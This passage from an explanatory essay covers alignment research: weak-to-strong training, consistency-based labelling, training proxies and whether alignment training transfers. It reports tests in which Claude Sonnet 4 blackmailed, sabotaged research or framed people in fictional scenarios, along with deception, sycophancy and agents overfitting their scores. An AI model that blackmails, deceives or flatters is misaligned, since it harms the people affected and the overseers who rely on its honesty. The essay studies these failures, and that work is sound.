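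The best method also worked on mathematics and on code, where the tests included harder problems than the training did. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on code. The researchers then used Anthropic's production training system to test a method on Claude Sonnet 4. The method had reached 0.78 in earlier experiments, but here it gained half a point, which could be chance. They suspect they drew out the large model's preferences poorly because they tried only one way of asking for them.

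### Training on a model's own consistency

A pupil that knows more than its teacher might not need one. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed internal coherence maximisation, which has a model label a set of examples itself and then searches for the labels that fit together best. A set of labels scores well if the model can predict each one from all the others, and loses points for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. In symbols, the search maximises

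$$\alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - (\text{number of contradictions}).$$

The model then trains on the result. This worked as well as training on gold labels, and better than training on labels from crowdworkers, for checking mathematics solutions, recognising truthful answers and comparing chat answers.

The method can draw out only concepts that already stand out to the model. When the researchers tested it on an arbitrary preference of their own, for poems that mention the sun, it did no better than chance. The search also has to fit many examples into the model's input at once, so it can't use long ones.

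Coherent labels can also be false. A model that always prefers the longer of two answers gives the same verdict in either order and never contradicts itself. Swapping every "true" and "false" in a set of labels may leave them just as easy to predict from one another. One method that Wen, Qiu and colleagues' agents devised searched the pupil's internal activity for a consistent division between better and worse answers. Consistency alone could not show which side was better, so the method used the weak teacher's labels to decide, and reached a PGR of 0.93. A few rough labels may therefore add a lot to a consistency method, provided the teacher is right more often than wrong. On a question where most evaluators make the same mistake, their labels would lead the method to pick the wrong side.

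### From a training proxy to the real task

A training proxy is an easier-to-check task that stands in for the real one. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model meant to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. Developers could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those results are known. To predict them well, the model may have to learn what drives other models' behaviour, which would also help it design experiments. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model will learn to predict their flawed results.

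Some people expect training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks to improve models at everything else too, and cite how well models already write. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing reliably, so models may write well because they were trained on feedback on writing itself. Models also do poorly on TASTE, the test of judging research proposals, which suggests that skill on checkable tasks does not transfer automatically.

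The best evidence for transfer concerns conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They compared several kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
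| None | | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations in which it also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last row, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so these examples resemble the test much less than the others. They worked as well with a fraction of the text. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit, while training on situations like the test had not reduced misbehaviour in the held-out audits.

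The quality of the advice mattered more than its subject. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour in the test was 19%. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped. In one experiment, it cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories were about anything related to blackmail.

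Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why some of these methods work, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test. Their experiments are good evidence that training can carry over to very different situations, but people could judge the behaviour in both the training and the test situations. The researchers could measure whether the training had worked because anyone who reads the transcript can recognise blackmail.

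A later assessment, also from Anthropic, is less hopeful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier account, because training on situations like the test produced a narrow change, and the researchers found the better method by trying many datasets and using a test that could show which worked better.

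### Ten failures that researchers can measure

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that looked for such training methods themselves. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, concealing uncertainty, and sycophancy, which here meant giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing methods. Each method was used to train a model with two to seven billion parameters for about half an hour.

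Each benchmark score was the fraction by which training closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five of these scores, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero overall.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always helped in conversations of one to five turns where another AI model tried to provoke the failure. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

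The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on each failure. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the AI method closed 85% of the gap and the human idea closed 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

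In an experiment closer to weak-to-strong training, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for this audit, so the score is weaker evidence of transfer than the results on unseen benchmarks.

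These results don't show what would happen with failures nobody can measure. The agents improved their methods by reading test scores, which don't exist for a failure without a test. The ten failures are also a selected group, since each was familiar and visible enough for someone to have built a benchmark for it. This selection matters for deception, for example. Researchers can test whether a model states something it knows to be false if they can find out what it knows, which is feasible for simple facts. When a model assesses a research proposal, they may not know the right answer or the model's own view. Training that makes a model honest about capital cities might also make it honest about proposals, but a benchmark of simple facts would give the same scores whether or not it did.

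A measure can also fail to capture the purpose of a task. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three sets of experiments at Arcadia Impact in which AI agents did safety research. The scores the agents tried to raise often didn't measure what the research was meant to achieve, and researchers who read the agents' long records often misunderstood what had happened.

### The objection that nobody can confirm transfer

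Bowkis and colleagues raise an objection that applies to training proxies in general:

1. Developers should rely on a proxy only if they have good reason to think that performance on it carries over to the real task.
2. The direct way to find out is to judge the model's work on the real task.
3. People can't judge that work reliably, which is why the developers used a proxy.

Therefore developers can't confirm directly that the proxy worked. More training on the proxy doesn't help. In the leap-year example, if two models have both learned "every fourth year", one that has answered a million questions about the twentieth century correctly is no more likely to be right about 2100 than one that has answered a thousand.

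The third premise covers two situations. In one, people can judge the work, but too slowly to train a model. A specialist took about a day and a half to review each solution in First Proof. At that rate, 10,000 training verdicts would take about 15,000 working days, while reviewing 100 solutions to see whether skill had transferred would take about 150. The objection fails in this situation because confirming transfer takes far fewer verdicts than training does. Developers could make the sample more informative by choosing questions that ordinary evaluators are known to misjudge, since a model that has learned to give correct answers would answer them differently from one that has learned to win approval.

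Where even the best experts judge badly, a sample of their verdicts won't help, so the objection still applies. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either learn to predict transfer without measuring it or find another way to evaluate the real task. For the second option, they look to methods such as debate, which have the weaknesses described earlier, and to questions whose answers become known later.

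### Predicting transfer from theory

Some theory exists for weak teachers and strong pupils. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) considers models that predict a number. Write $E(A,B)$ for the average squared difference between $A$'s numbers and $B$'s. Under certain assumptions,

$$E(\text{pupil}, \text{truth}) \le E(\text{teacher}, \text{truth}) - E(\text{pupil}, \text{teacher}).$$

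The student model's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. This result is useful because researchers can measure disagreement without knowing the correct answers.

The basic version assumes that the pupil can represent the truth, that it fits the teacher's labels as closely as it can, and that the set of rules it can learn is convex, meaning that a blend of any two is also in the set. The pupil then learns the rule in its set nearest to the teacher's. If the teacher's rule is outside the set, the pupil's rule is closer than the teacher's to every rule in the set, including the truth.

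All of the guaranteed gain therefore comes from mistakes the pupil can't reproduce. If the pupil can represent the teacher's mistakes as well as the truth, the nearest rule is the teacher's own. The pupil then copies it exactly, the disagreement is zero, and the theorem guarantees no gain. Burns and colleagues worry about this case, in which a model has learned how people judge and can imitate their errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for classifiers. It traces the main limits to the teacher's quality and the training objective, and warns against training the pupil for too long.

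Transfer between different tasks is even harder to predict. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on different documents about the values each should have, then gave both the same training on how to behave. The models ended up with different values. A theory based only on the shared training examples would have predicted the same result for both.

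In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith suggests that AI agents could do much of the experimental work for a "behavioral science of generalization". Thousands of cheap experiments could show which kinds of training carry over to which tasks. Every experiment would need a task with known answers, so applying the findings to an uncheckable task would itself rely on transfer. Such reliance can be justified. People trust predictions of future eclipses because the theory behind them has correctly predicted many others. Researchers still mostly find out whether training carries over by trying it, but a theory of transfer would earn similar trust if it correctly predicted when training would carry over and when it would fail, across many kinds of task.

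### Waiting for the answers

Some questions only become checkable later. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing models on research projects too recent for the models to have read about. To compare proxies, researchers could train several copies of a model, each on a different proxy, and see which copy best predicts how such projects turned out.

The supply of such projects is limited because each new model has read more recent research than the last, so it has seen the results of more of them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that more finished projects are available for testing older, weaker models, but using those models means assuming that a proxy that worked for a weak model will work for a strong one. The answers also have to stay hidden. A model with internet access can look them up, and developers who keep adjusting their training until the score rises will start to fit the test, as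 Wen, Qiu and colleagues' agents did.

A useful test also needs many questions. If a model answers 60% of 100 questions correctly, the margin of error on its accuracy is about ten percentage points, and halving that margin requires 400 questions. Predicting the results of 400 experiments may be feasible, but collecting the outcomes of 400 ambitious research programmes could take decades.

Delayed checks therefore suit some of the four running examples better than others. The leap-year program can be checked without delay, because somebody can enter 2100 today. Other mathematicians may find a gap in a proof within months if they build on the result, or never if they don't. For statins, researchers could ask a model to predict the results of large trials that are about to report, which would test its medical judgement years before any one patient's outcome is known. A research proposal can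 be checked this way only if someone carries it out.

Waiting to see what happens is least useful for judging whether the next AI model is safe to release, because developers may learn that it is unsafe only when it causes the harm they wanted to prevent. They can test earlier models this way if those models were too weak to do much damage, but more capable models may behave differently, so developers would still need a reason to think that the next model resembles the earlier ones.
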